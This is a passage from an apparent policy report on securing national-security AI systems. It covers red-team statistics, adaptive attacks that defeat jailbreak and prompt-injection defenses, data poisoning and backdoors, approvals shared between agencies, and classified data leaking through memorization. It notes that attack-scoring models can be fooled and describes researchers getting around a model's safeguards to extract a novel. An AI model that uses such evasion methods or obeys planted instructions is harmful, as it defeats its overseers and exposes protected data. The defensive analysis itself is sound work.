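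A red team can also test too little of the system. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that current teams concentrate on flaws in the model and overlook how it interacts with users and its surroundings. A team that only typed questions into the assistant might not discover that the search program ignored analysts' permissions.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, treats AI red-teaming as a specialized form of the cyber red-teaming that agencies already know. One difference is that AI systems often contain flaws that nobody can patch, so after a successful attack an agency may have to remove one of the system's tools.

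### What a clean test result proves

Suppose each attempt to plant an instruction succeeds with probability p. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). After 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%. A rule that attacks must succeed less than 1% of the time therefore gives little protection against an adversary who can plant instructions in hundreds of documents.

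If testers make 300 independent attempts to defeat a system and all of them fail, the true success rate of attacks could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the success rate, p, at which 300 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives a p of about 1%. Attacks on a system that passed all 300 tests could therefore still succeed nearly 1% of the time, and at that rate an adversary would probably defeat the system within 100 attempts.

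Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives nearly the same bound, so testers need about 3,000 clean tests to support a limit of 0.1%. One successful attack in 300 attempts raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Testers would then need about 470 attempts in total, with no second success, to bring it back to 1%.

The bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Testers learn much less from rewording one idea 300 times than from trying 300 different attacks.

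### Attackers who learn from failure

An adaptive attacker studies each failure and changes the next attempt, so the attempts are not independent. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by one percentage point. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 90%, compared with 18% if the chance had stayed at 1%. The formula for independent attempts can also overstate the risk. If a particular wording never works on a model, sending it 100 times does not raise the chance of success.

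In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how much it matters whether attackers adapt to a defense. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defenses' creators had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but researchers in the field typically tested with a fixed list of known attacks or with automated methods not adjusted to the defense.

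For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the adaptive attack they thought most likely to work. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and checked the successful attacks by hand. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Kind of defense | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
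|---|---|---|
| **Added instructions** (3 defenses) | Extra text steers the model back to the user's request or away from harmful answers | Above 95% for all three |
| **Training on known attacks** (3) | The model learns from examples to resist attacks | 96% to 100% |
| **Filters** (4) | A separate program looks for suspicious text | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| **Hidden checks** (2) | The system runs a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Every case for one; 76% for the other, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

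A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against one of the specially trained models, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. On a selection of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

These rates don't predict how often an adversary would succeed against a classified network. Nasr and colleagues mostly followed the test procedure from each defense's original publication, so the rates can't be used to rank the defenses either. Their attackers could try repeatedly, and those attacking the filters saw a confidence score after each attempt. An adversary that plants a memo would rarely get that feedback, but the 76% result suggests that keeping a defense secret gives only modest protection.

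Models have improved since 2025, but Google DeepMind's tests in fall 2026 found a similar gap between old attacks and adaptive ones. Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks therefore still makes it look much safer than it is.

A rule that sets a maximum success rate for attacks should specify how many attempts the attacker gets, what they know about the defenses, what feedback they receive and whether people take part in the attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that even then, an experiment cannot prove that a defense is robust, only that a serious attempt to break it failed. They also warn that AI models used to score the results can be fooled, so people should check at least a sample.

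Fixed lists of attacks are still useful because they are cheap to run and quickly show whether an update has made a system worse. An agency could run one on every system and use its red team only on systems where a successful attack would do serious harm.

### DARPA's battlefield tests

Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can examine the model. It is uncertain whether the same attacks would work in a military operation. DARPA's *SABER* states that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The SABER program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build an exemplary red team that can measure those risks in realistic conditions.

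Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, described the plan to potential contractors in March 2025 in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025). Under the plan, the red team will combine physical tricks, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare, such as interference with signals. In a first nine-month exercise, it will try to slow a self-driving vehicle on difficult terrain. In a second, it will try to make an autonomous drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission.

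The team will also receive different amounts of information about the system under attack, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). That should help show how much laboratory results depend on knowledge a real enemy would lack.

Each exercise has four experiments. DARPA will score the red team in each with the formula:

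R = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

For the vehicle, P is average speed under attack divided by normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the three weights add to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team. Compared with the first experiment, the program aims to raise R by 20% by the third experiment and by 40% by the fourth.

Suppose the weights are equal, the attack halves the vehicle's speed, and T and C are both 1, so that R is 1.2. If the team learns to produce the same attack in half the time, R rises 25%, to 1.5, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Attacks that are faster to produce are a real danger because an enemy can use them more often. But an official deciding whether the vehicle meets a minimum would need to know its speed under attack, which cannot be worked out from R alone.

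In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that testing had been "overly focused on the model", when an enemy could also manipulate the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. SABER should correct this for vehicles and drones, but it does not cover language models, so its results would be of limited use to the team behind the document assistant.

DARPA does not appear to have published any findings, which is unsurprising given the schedule. The program is scheduled to last 24 months, and the first four are for preparation. BAE Systems, a defense company, received a $3.9 million contract for the work in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the program began around then, the first exercise will end around March 2027.

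### Orders for standard tests and a test range

In section 5(f) of the White House memorandum NSPM-11, President Trump ordered standard test methods for national security AI. The Secretary of War, acting through the NSA Director, and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October 2026 to submit them to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. The methods must cover "conformity verification and sustainment of high-security AI systems", which presumably means checking that a system meets its requirements and continues to meet them as it changes.

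The deadline was for submitting the methods. They are to be published only "where appropriate", and some may be classified. None appears to be public. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page lists developing and evaluating security practices among the center's aims but contains no test methods.

The officials had only 120 days for a difficult task. NIST's *Outline* explains that the agency's planned civilian standard for AI TEVV put specific methods in an appendix because they were diverse and some were immature. The national security version may therefore standardize who tests a system and what they must record more than how they attack it.

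Agencies could publish the rules of a test, such as the number of attempts and the scoring method, while keeping the attacks secret and changing them regularly. If the attacks were public, suppliers could train models to pass the test, and adversaries could look for attacks it left out. But suppliers need to know the rules to prepare, and outside experts need to see them to point out mistakes.

In section 4(b) of the memorandum, President Trump gave officials until 3 September 2026 to write a roadmap for advanced computing resources, which should include an AI test range for national security uses. The range depends on money from Congress, and the memorandum does not give its location or opening date.

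In his 2025 presentation, Bastian said the Pentagon needed such a range because it had no testing ground where AI red teams could combine physical and digital attacks. He said it also lacked proper guidelines for certifying the teams. On a range, a red team could attack a copy of the document assistant, with an archive of invented reports, without endangering the real system.

### When to test again

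A test result applies to the version of the system that was tested, with the data and tools it had at the time. The table lists suggested retests for the document assistant after different changes.

| Change | What may be different | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| **New model version** | Any of the model's behavior | Accuracy, fixed attacks and resistance to a red team |
| **New training data** | The same, plus possible backdoors and memorized secrets | The same, plus attempts to extract the new data |
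| **New kind of document** | Where an attacker can hide instructions | Attacks that use that kind of document |
| **New tool or permission** | The harm a misled model can do | Attempts to misuse the tool, alone and with the others |
| **Better attacking methods** | Nothing in the system, but old results may be too favorable | Resistance to a red team with the new methods |

The archive may receive thousands of documents a day, so the agency can't retest the assistant after each one. It is more practical to retest when a new kind of source arrives, such as the first transcripts of captured audio or the first documents in another language. A new tool can also justify a retest, even if the model has become no easier to mislead. If the agency let the assistant send email, a planted instruction that would previously have spoiled a summary could make the assistant send a secret to the wrong person.

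An agency can't retest a changed system unless it knows the system has changed. NSPM-11's ban on material modifications without government approval should help, but the memorandum does not define "material". An agency that stores the weights itself can treat any change to the file as a new version and at least run the fixed tests on it. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the agency needs a contract that requires notice of every change.

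The Department of Defense reviews controls annually, but a red-team result can go out of date sooner because better attacking models can defeat a system that nobody has altered. An agency should also retest its most sensitive systems when a much better attacking model or method appears.

An update that corrects a serious flaw may be too urgent to wait weeks for a red team to retest the system. The agency could run the fixed set of tests in a few hours, install the update with the previous version ready to restore, and have the red team test the system while it is in use. A new tool is rarely that urgent, so the red team can usually finish before the tool is put into use.

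## How common guidance lets agencies share AI systems

Red-teaming an AI system can take weeks, so agencies would save a lot of work if they could rely on each other's results. President Biden made interoperability one of the two purposes of the minimum guidance he ordered in NSM-25. But two agencies can meet the same security minimum and still be unable to share a model, sometimes for reasons unrelated to security.

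### Four kinds of interoperability

Interoperability means organizations can use each other's systems and data. For example, an Army unit could use a launcher classifier that an intelligence agency built.

The Army's systems have to connect to the classifier, which may accept only images of a certain size or run only on a chip the Army doesn't have. Engineers solve such problems with common interfaces and file formats.

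Both organizations also have to interpret the data the same way. If the intelligence agency labels every vehicle that can carry a missile as a launcher, but the Army uses the term only for vehicles with a missile on board, the Army will overestimate the threat, and the software will not report an error. To prevent this, the two organizations have to agree on definitions and record them with the data.

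Next, the Army needs a security approval. Its authorizing official has to be satisfied with the intelligence agency's tests or order new ones.

Finally, the Army needs legal permission to use the model. The intelligence agency's contract may license it only for the agency's own staff, and the supplier of the training images may have restricted the use of anything made from them.

Common security guidance mainly helps with the approval. If both organizations start from the same baseline and use the same names for controls, the Army's official can read the other agency's evidence without translating it. Common guidance can also help connect two systems, which need compatible encryption to set up a secure link. But it doesn't resolve differences in how the organizations define a launcher, or give a security official the authority to extend a license.

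### NSM-25's plans for sharing

The White House argued in section 4.1(j) of NSM-25 that agencies needed better coordination to share resources and benefit from the "economies of scale" of the most advanced AI models. One general-purpose model can translate, summarize and write code, so several agencies could split the cost of buying, testing and protecting it.

Section 4.1(k) told the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to issue or revise guidance on sharing. It had to cover four subjects:

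- How agencies should organize AI research and deployment that involved several national security institutions.
- How they could develop and buy general-purpose AI together, so that several could use it while each kept control of its sensitive data.
- How to align their AI policies and procedures.
- How the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would tell each other when a contractor's AI system showed risks to safety, security or civil liberties.

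A separate working group had to recommend purchasing rules that favored interoperable products and let agencies share AI as widely as appropriate. Those rules could have helped agencies connect their systems and license AI for shared use, and aligned policies could have helped with approvals. None of the provisions specifically addressed the meaning of data. They also gave agencies no new legal permission to share, because President Biden limited sharing to what existing law allowed.

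The White House took a more direct approach in NSPM-11, giving four officials, including the NSA Director, until 3 October 2026 to start joint exchanges for AI data and models that agencies could reach from several separately protected networks. The Army unit might find the launcher classifier in such an exchange. But inclusion in an exchange does not count as security approval, so the Army's official would still have to decide whether to accept the model.

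### How one agency reuses another's approval

Under reciprocity, an agency reuses another's security evidence but makes its own authorization decision. This is because an authorization to operate covers the people and procedures around a system as well as its technology, all for a particular mission, according to *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Carroll, 2026). The same software used for a different mission normally needs a separate authorization.

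Section 4.2 of the Department of Defense (DoD) AI tailoring guide covers reciprocity. The receiving organization must review the system's test results, assessment and authorization documents, and purchase records, as well as the processes and team that developed it. It must then check that these meet the requirements and security objectives of the new use.

Suppose a second agency wants the document assistant that 400 analysts use on a Secret network. It would probably go through five steps:

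1. It finds out that the assistant exists and has an approval.
2. It asks the first agency for the evidence, including the list of known weaknesses that nobody has fixed.
3. It compares the first agency's use of the assistant with its own plans.
4. Its assessors test whatever is different.
5. Its authorizing official decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the two agencies agree in writing on who will monitor and update the assistant.

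Suppose the second agency has its own data center and wants the assistant to read intercepted emails as well as captured memos. The table shows how much of the evidence the agency could reuse.

| Evidence from the first agency | Can the second agency reuse it? | What it still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Scan of the model file** | Yes, for the same version | That its copy has the same hash |
| **Records of the supplier and the training** | Mostly | That the supplier will also notify it of changes |
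| **Tests of analysts' permissions** | Partly | That the assistant follows its own permission rules |
| **Red-team results** | Partly | Attacks hidden in emails |
| **Protections in the data center** | No | The protections in its own data center |
| **Decision to accept the risk** | No | Whether its own official accepts the risk |

The comparison is harder for AI than for most software. A payroll program works much the same way in two offices, but the assistant's resistance to planted instructions depends on what it reads and what its tools can do. According to the guide, there is also no universal answer to how much security evidence is enough for a model, so two careful officials could read the same file and disagree.

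### Why officials refuse

Carroll gives three reasons why reciprocity fails. First, authorizing officials ask for different controls and documents, even for similar systems. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen such officials, and they do not all follow the same process. Second, evidence is hard to find and interpret. Staff can't search across the databases where organizations keep it, and the original official has to approve each request for access. Third, authorizing officials have little to gain from accepting someone else's work. Because they are held responsible for breaches but not for delays, it is safer for them to ask for another document.

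Carroll uses an imaginary swarm of commercial AI drones to show how reciprocity becomes "replication with extra steps." An Air Force official approves the swarm, and an Army unit wants to use it in much the same way. The Army's official agrees to look at the Air Force file but is unfamiliar with its format, prefers other controls and declines to approve the swarm. The program's manager could appeal to the Pentagon's chief information officer, but troops need the drones, so the manager prepares a new file for the Army. The swarm also handles sensitive intelligence, and the intelligence agencies have their own approval process, so it needs a third file.

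These obstacles exist within a single department, even though all its systems have had to use the same control instruction since 2023. A common baseline is therefore not enough for reciprocity. To make evidence reusable, guidance for AI would also have to specify how assessors test a model and record the results. An official can interpret "attacks succeeded in 2% of attempts" only if the file also describes the attacks.

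### What auditors found

Officials have pressed for reciprocity for at least ten years. In October 2016, the DoD's chief information officer reminded the department's organizations that its policy "presumes acceptance of existing test and assessment results". He complained that they often did not even evaluate one another's evidence. In a 2024 memo, the Deputy Secretary of Defense was still calling for a "culture of collaboration" in security testing and reciprocity.

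The most detailed public evidence comes from the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Use of Cybersecurity Reciprocity* (2021). The auditors checked whether four organizations had each shared their files in the department's main database, appointed people to search for reusable approvals, and approved a set of common controls for all their systems to inherit. U.S. Transportation Command and the Defense Health Agency had done all three.

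The Defense Logistics Agency had taken none of the three steps. Its staff had unticked the box that made the agency's files visible to others because they thought its systems were unique and of no use to anyone else. The Defense Human Resources Activity had shared its files but had not taken the other two steps, a lapse the auditors attributed to a reorganization. Both organizations corrected the problems during the audit. The chief information officer had not been checking whether organizations complied.

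The auditors measured whether organizations were prepared to reuse approvals, not how often officials accepted them, so two out of four is not a success rate for reciprocity. The audit is also weak evidence about national security systems, because organizations were allowed to withhold files on classified systems from the database. Carroll looked for government figures on how long approvals take and found no benchmarks, so nobody can calculate how much time reciprocity saves overall.

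Agencies can also accept another agency's approval with too few checks. Naval auditors found four systems that the Navy and Marine Corps had accepted through reciprocity without a written agreement on who would maintain and monitor them, according to a DoD Inspector General summary. Without such an agreement for an AI model, each side might assume that the other was watching for drift. The DoD Inspector General later audited how the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps used three commercial cloud services that already had approval. The military branches' authorizing officials had not reviewed all the required documentation, so they may not have known about some of the risks, according to MeriTalk.

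Sharing has worked better for security controls that are the same everywhere. Air Force auditors found that systems had inherited 21,936 controls from five common packages, which saved more than 10,000 hours. Carroll reports that software designed for one of the military's pre-approved computing platforms can inherit more than 80% of its required controls from the platform.

Agencies would therefore probably gain most by first sharing the secure servers that models run on, because the evidence that those servers are secure changes little from one user to the next. They would still have to test the model for each new use, but could start from the results of earlier tests.

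Carroll recommends going further, with automatic reciprocity for certain kinds of systems that meet published critical controls. An approval from any military or intelligence official would let all the services use such a system, apart from a list of exceptions such as nuclear command. This "presumption of adequacy", as Carroll calls it, seems similar to the policy that officials were already ignoring in 2016, except that an official could no longer quietly decline to accept another's approval.

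This would suit a launcher classifier that two services use on the same kind of image. It would be risky for a document assistant whose new owner wanted to add email, because nobody would have tested the email function, the most dangerous part of the system. Carroll wants AI red teams to test systems continuously, which could find such weaknesses, but perhaps only after the assistant had sent secret information to the wrong person.

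### The portal for common rules

In NSPM-12, the White House ordered an online library, or portal, of CNSS guidance. The portal must be machine-readable, but the memorandum does not specify a format or set a deadline for opening it.

Machine-readable rules have a fixed structure that software can process. A rule on model files might have an ID number, a version, a date and a list of the systems it covers. An agency's software could compare the rule with the assistant's security plan and report that the plan omits hash checks. If the committee changed the rule, the software could list every affected system, so staff wouldn't have to reread hundreds of pages.

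Carroll recommends that the military and intelligence agencies adopt the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a NIST format for this kind of information. Agencies could keep their own software as long as it produced records in the common format. OSCAL could also hold the evidence for a particular system, so a second agency would no longer have to copy it by hand from one template to another.

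NSPM-12 requires the portal to contain the rules, but not evidence that systems meet them. The committee's staff must also provide a "collaborative environment" where owners and operators could exchange that evidence, but the memorandum doesn't require them to share it or to accept one another's approvals. The portal should therefore help agencies agree on what a system must do, but it will be much less help in checking whether another agency's system does it.

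An intruder who obtained a collection of assessments from many agencies would learn which systems had unfixed flaws. Carroll, who proposes AI agents that would gather assessments for reuse, warns about this danger and wants agencies to try the idea first on unclassified systems where a breach would do little harm.

Many agencies may also need new equipment before they can use machine-readable rules. In GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems*, former Homeland Security official Hemant Baidwan describes agencies with old systems, manual reporting, incomplete inventories and security tools that don't connect to each other. An agency that doesn't know which models it runs can't check them against a rule, even a machine-readable one.

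### Sharing with allies

The NSA and agencies from America's closest intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) jointly wrote the NSA's 2024 sheet on deploying AI. Several allied agencies also contributed to the NSA's later guidance on AI data, supply chains and agents. These documents are advice, and none of the governments has to accept a system just because another government has followed that advice.

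Joint advice can still make sharing easier. Engineers from two countries can start a project with the same names for attacks and safeguards. If the advice recommends signed model files, both countries are more likely to have the software to check the signatures. A supplier that sells to all five governments will probably face similar questions from each, so it can prepare much of its evidence once.

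An American official can't assume that a British system meets the American minimum just because both governments endorsed the same guidance. Someone has to test the system, and the official has to be able to see the results, which may be secret. The governments need an agreement on which tests each will accept, what each may release, and who must report an incident. NSPM-12 lets the NSA Director, as National Manager, make agreements with foreign governments about national security systems. If a foreign intelligence service is involved, he must coordinate with the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the CIA.

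President Biden's NSM-25 gave the Pentagon 150 days to study whether the United States could develop and use AI jointly with selected allies. The study had to list possible partners and propose ways to test joint systems at the right classification level. The public text of NSPM-11 has no similar order. It directs the Secretary of State to plan how to share findings about threatening foreign AI with allies, which requires sharing analysis but not models.

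Allies can avoid much of the approval problem by sharing results instead of models. Australia and the United States could each run their own launcher classifier and exchange lists of suspected launchers. They would need to agree on what counts as a launcher, and each list should record which model produced it. If one country discovered a backdoor in its classifier, the other could find and recheck the affected entries.

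### Whether common rules improve security

Common rules should help the weakest agencies most, because they have the fewest specialists to write their own. The rules also help agencies that exchange data, since shared data is only as safe as the least secure system that holds it. If reciprocity saves assessors from repeating routine scans, they have more time to look for unusual attacks.

The main argument against common rules is that they can spread a common weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that ten agencies each have a 5% chance per year that an attacker compromises their AI. If the agencies use different models and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and the chance that all ten are is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model and the only danger is a flaw that affects every copy, either all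 of them are compromised or none are, so the chance that all ten are compromised is 5%.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one agency is compromised | Chance that all ten are |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten independent models** | 40% | Almost zero |
| **Two independent models, each shared by five agencies** | About 10% | 0.25% |
| **One shared model with a shared flaw** | 5% | 5% |

Every row averages half a compromised agency per year, so the best arrangement depends on the kind of harm. If all ten agencies hold the same secret report, a single breach exposes it, so the shared model is safer in this example. If the country needs at least one working warning center, separate models are far safer. Sharing may therefore be more acceptable where the main concern is confidentiality than where it is availability.

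Real agencies fall between these extremes, because some weaknesses come from the model and others from local mistakes, such as giving an analyst the wrong permissions. Suppose a shared flaw contributes a 1% chance of compromise and each agency's own mistakes bring its total to 5%. The chance that at least one of ten agencies is compromised is then about 34%, and the chance that all ten are is about 1%. A small shared risk can account for nearly all the chance of every agency being compromised at once.

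The calculation leaves out how agencies and adversaries would respond to sharing. Ten agencies that shared a model could pool their money to test it, which might reduce the 5%. They could also install the same fix everywhere. But a model used by ten agencies would be a more valuable target, so an adversary would have reason to spend much longer looking for a flaw.

Agencies can follow the same rules while using different models. For example, ten agencies could all check their models' origins and use ten different suppliers. But reciprocity could lead them to the same model, because an already approved model is the quickest to adopt. The exchanges in NSPM-11 may have a similar effect by making a few models easy to obtain.

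In NSPM-11, the White House also told defense and intelligence agencies to update their purchasing by 3 October 2026 so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors. Having several suppliers could limit shared flaws, but only if agencies use different models for important work. If five suppliers have contracts but nine of ten agencies choose the same one, most of the shared risk remains.

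Models from different companies may also have the same weaknesses. Developers train them on many of the same websites and use the same software libraries, and some prompt injections work across model families. Shared weaknesses would raise the chance of losing all ten agencies in the two-model example above 0.25%. An agency that runs two models side by side must also protect both. The second model adds resilience if it can take over from the first, but if both have access to the same secrets, an attacker can target the weaker one.

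Agencies that reuse an assessment also inherit its mistakes. Suppose an assessor has a 30% chance of finding a particular backdoor. If ten agencies rely on one assessment, the chance of finding the backdoor stays at 30%, whereas the chance that at least one of ten independent assessors would find it is about 97%. In practice, ten assessors with the same checklist would probably miss many of the same things, and a discovery by one protects the other agencies only if they hear about it.

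NSPM-12 could help with the warnings. It directed the National Manager to share information on threats and weaknesses in NSS and, by 11 August 2026, to recommend new standards for reporting incidents. After the committee adopts the standards, agencies have 60 days to update their policies. But an agency that finds a backdoor before anyone has used it might not consider the discovery an incident, so the standards should specify whether it must report the backdoor.

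Uniform rules can also become outdated for every agency at once. The NSA's 2025 suggestion to dilute poisoned data with clean data was voluntary, so agencies could drop it as soon as research undermined it. If it had been a minimum requirement, every agency would have had to keep spending money on a weak defense until a committee changed the rule.

Supporters of common rules reply that agencies can still differ in what they do beyond the minimum. Baidwan told GovCIO Media & Research that the goal should be consistent standards, not identical environments. This argument is convincing for a requirement such as testing each new version of a model, since agencies can use different tests. It is less convincing for a rule that names a particular filter or scanner, because an attacker who learns to defeat that product can use the same method against every agency.

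Variety also has a drawback, since each additional local requirement gives an official one more reason to reject another agency's approval. Baidwan expects such friction when the committee adds special rules for classified systems, and considers it necessary. Agencies can reduce the friction by recording evidence in a strict format while staying flexible about how they look for flaws. The second agency to adopt the document assistant could accept the first agency's scans and use the time saved to have its own red team try attacks that the first team had not.

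## Moving models and data between classification levels

Two agencies that accept each other's tests and have connected their systems may still be unable to share a model because of the data it was trained on. The United States keeps Secret and Top Secret information on separate networks. Within each network, people may see only what their work requires, a rule called need to know. An analyst who studies North Korean missiles has no automatic right to a colleague's reports on the Russian navy, even if both have the same clearance.

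A database can enforce need to know by checking a user's permissions before it opens a file. Language models have no such check built in, as *DOMBA* (2024) points out, and a model trained on reports with different access restrictions may draw on any of them to answer any user. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at a Washington think tank, warned that such a model could reveal an operative's name to military users without the necessary clearance, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*.

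The Pentagon may soon face this problem on a large scale. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes plans, reported in March 2026, to let companies train military versions of their models on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Until then, models on classified networks could be used on such material but not trained on it. Companies would train a copy of their model in accredited data centers. The Pentagon intended to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. By September it had begun deploying "military-tuned" models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), though the tuning may not have involved classified data.

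### Four ways a model can spill secrets

Spillage is the transfer of classified information onto a system that is not authorized to hold it. It is usually an accident, such as an officer attaching a Secret report to an unclassified email, and staff respond by finding and erasing every copy. The White House's NSPM-11 includes recovery from spillage in "AI incident response" but does not explain how the term "spillage" applies to a model. Showing a report to a cleared colleague who has no need to know is a different violation, but a model can cause it in the same ways as spillage.

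| Where the secret is | How it can leak | How staff can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| **Original training data** | The weights retain passages, and so may every model built on them | Train a new model without the secret |
| **Fine-tuning data** | The fine-tuned weights retain passages | Return to the version from before the fine-tuning |
| **Retrieval store** | The search program ignores permissions, or an answer combines several passages | Delete the passages, the index entries and any logs that quote them |
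| **Conversation memory** | The tool reuses saved notes in another user's session or on another project | Delete the saved conversations and summaries |

Few agencies would train a large language model from scratch on classified text, so fine-tuning is a more likely way for classified information to get into a model's weights. Conversation memory is probably the easiest risk to overlook, because saving a conversation changes neither the weights nor the archive. If an analyst pastes a Top Secret paragraph into an assistant on a Secret network, the tool may save a summary and use it in an answer weeks later.

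### How much of its training data a model can repeat

The risk from fine-tuning depends heavily on how often a secret appears in the data. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) trained four small models, of roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters, on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 email addresses and phone numbers that stood in for secrets, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted each model with the text that had come just before a secret and checked whether it produced the rest.

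LLaMA-3.2-1B produced 16% of the secrets that had appeared five times, 64% of those that had appeared 10 times and 95% at 20 times. Gemma-3-1B produced almost none of the secrets that had appeared up to 10 times, but 62% of those that had appeared 50 times. To check that repetition was the cause, the researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at different frequencies. It produced none after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after 10.

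A code name that recurs in dozens of reports is therefore at much greater risk of exposure than a detail that appears once. The attacker in these tests knew the exact words that preceded the secret, which an outsider usually would not know. But earlier research found that larger models memorize more, and agencies will mostly want larger models.

Noor and colleagues also tested differential privacy, a training method that limits the effect of any single example by capping its influence and adding random noise. If M is the training process, D and D′ are two data sets that differ by one example, and S is any set of possible resulting models, the method guarantees that:

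P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, one example can make a result at most about 148 times (e^5) more likely, apart from the allowance δ. At this setting, none of the 9,600 attempts to extract a secret succeeded, but accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47% for LLaMA and from 87% to 74% for Gemma-2-2B.

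The guarantee covers one example at a time. Under the standard rule for groups, ε is multiplied by the number of examples that contain the secret, so a code name in 50 examples has an ε of 250, which guarantees practically nothing. The experiments found no leaks at 50 appearances, which is encouraging, but they tested only particular attacks.

Other defenses also reduce the risk without removing it. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares four and finds that all could be improved and that differential privacy is especially sensitive to its settings. *TRAP* (2026) describes a training penalty on memorization that lowered the worst leakage in models of up to 8 billion parameters, with little loss of usefulness.

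Commercial models can repeat much longer texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied and reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter novel. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96% after the researchers got around its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. Most of the experiments on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. A famous novel probably appears in training data many times, so these results apply more to a much-copied report than to an obscure one.

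A model's weights may contain a report even if testers fail to extract it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared the probability that a model assigns to a passage from its training data with the probability it assigns to similar text it had never seen. For Llama 3.1 70B, a probability as low as 10^-27 could be evidence that the model had memorized a passage from a book, although someone questioning the model would need about 10^27 attempts to see that passage once.

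Someone who has a model's weights can directly calculate the probability the model assigns to any sentence. A foreign service that suspected three officials of spying could write the same sentence with each name and compare the probabilities. One sentence would be weak evidence, but the service could try hundreds. Releasing the weights is therefore riskier than only letting people put questions to the model.

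Investigators can also wrongly conclude that a model was trained on classified text. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B completed short Wikipedia passages that weren't in its training data about 24% as often as passages that were. A model on an unclassified network could therefore produce a phrase from a Secret report without having been trained on the report. The agency would need to compare the phrase with similar ones before treating the model's weights as the source of a spill.

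### Moving models up and down

A commercial model has not learned any of an agency's secrets, so moving it up to a classified network puts few of them at risk. The main danger is to integrity, because the file may contain a backdoor or malicious code. Agencies can reduce that risk by checking signatures and testing the model in isolation, and they now regularly accept it. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the companies' models will run on Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's categories for classified cloud networks. *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* (The Decoder) reports that the NSA and US Cyber Command also set up a task force on using commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks.

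Moving a model to a higher classification level can also lead to a transfer back down, because suppliers want to know when their models fail. An error report that quotes an analyst's question may contain Secret information.

Moving a model or its outputs to a lower classification level mainly threatens confidentiality, so the cross-domain solutions that connect the networks mainly check downward transfers for secrets. They check upward transfers mainly for malware, and some use hardware that physically allows data to flow only upward. A typical solution for downward transfers accepts only a few simple file formats, checks the classification label, strips out hidden content such as earlier drafts, and searches for forbidden words. If the text is too varied for fixed rules, a person reads it and decides whether to release it.

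Nobody can check a model's weights for classified content by reading them. A model with 8 billion parameters fills about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training spreads the effect of one report over many of these parameters, which also encode grammar, geography and everything else the model has learned. Searching the file for a code name would find nothing, even if the model would write the code name when asked. Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning would show which ones had changed, but not what classified information they encode. A reviewer can question the model instead, but will find only what those questions draw out.

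### The Oversight Office notice

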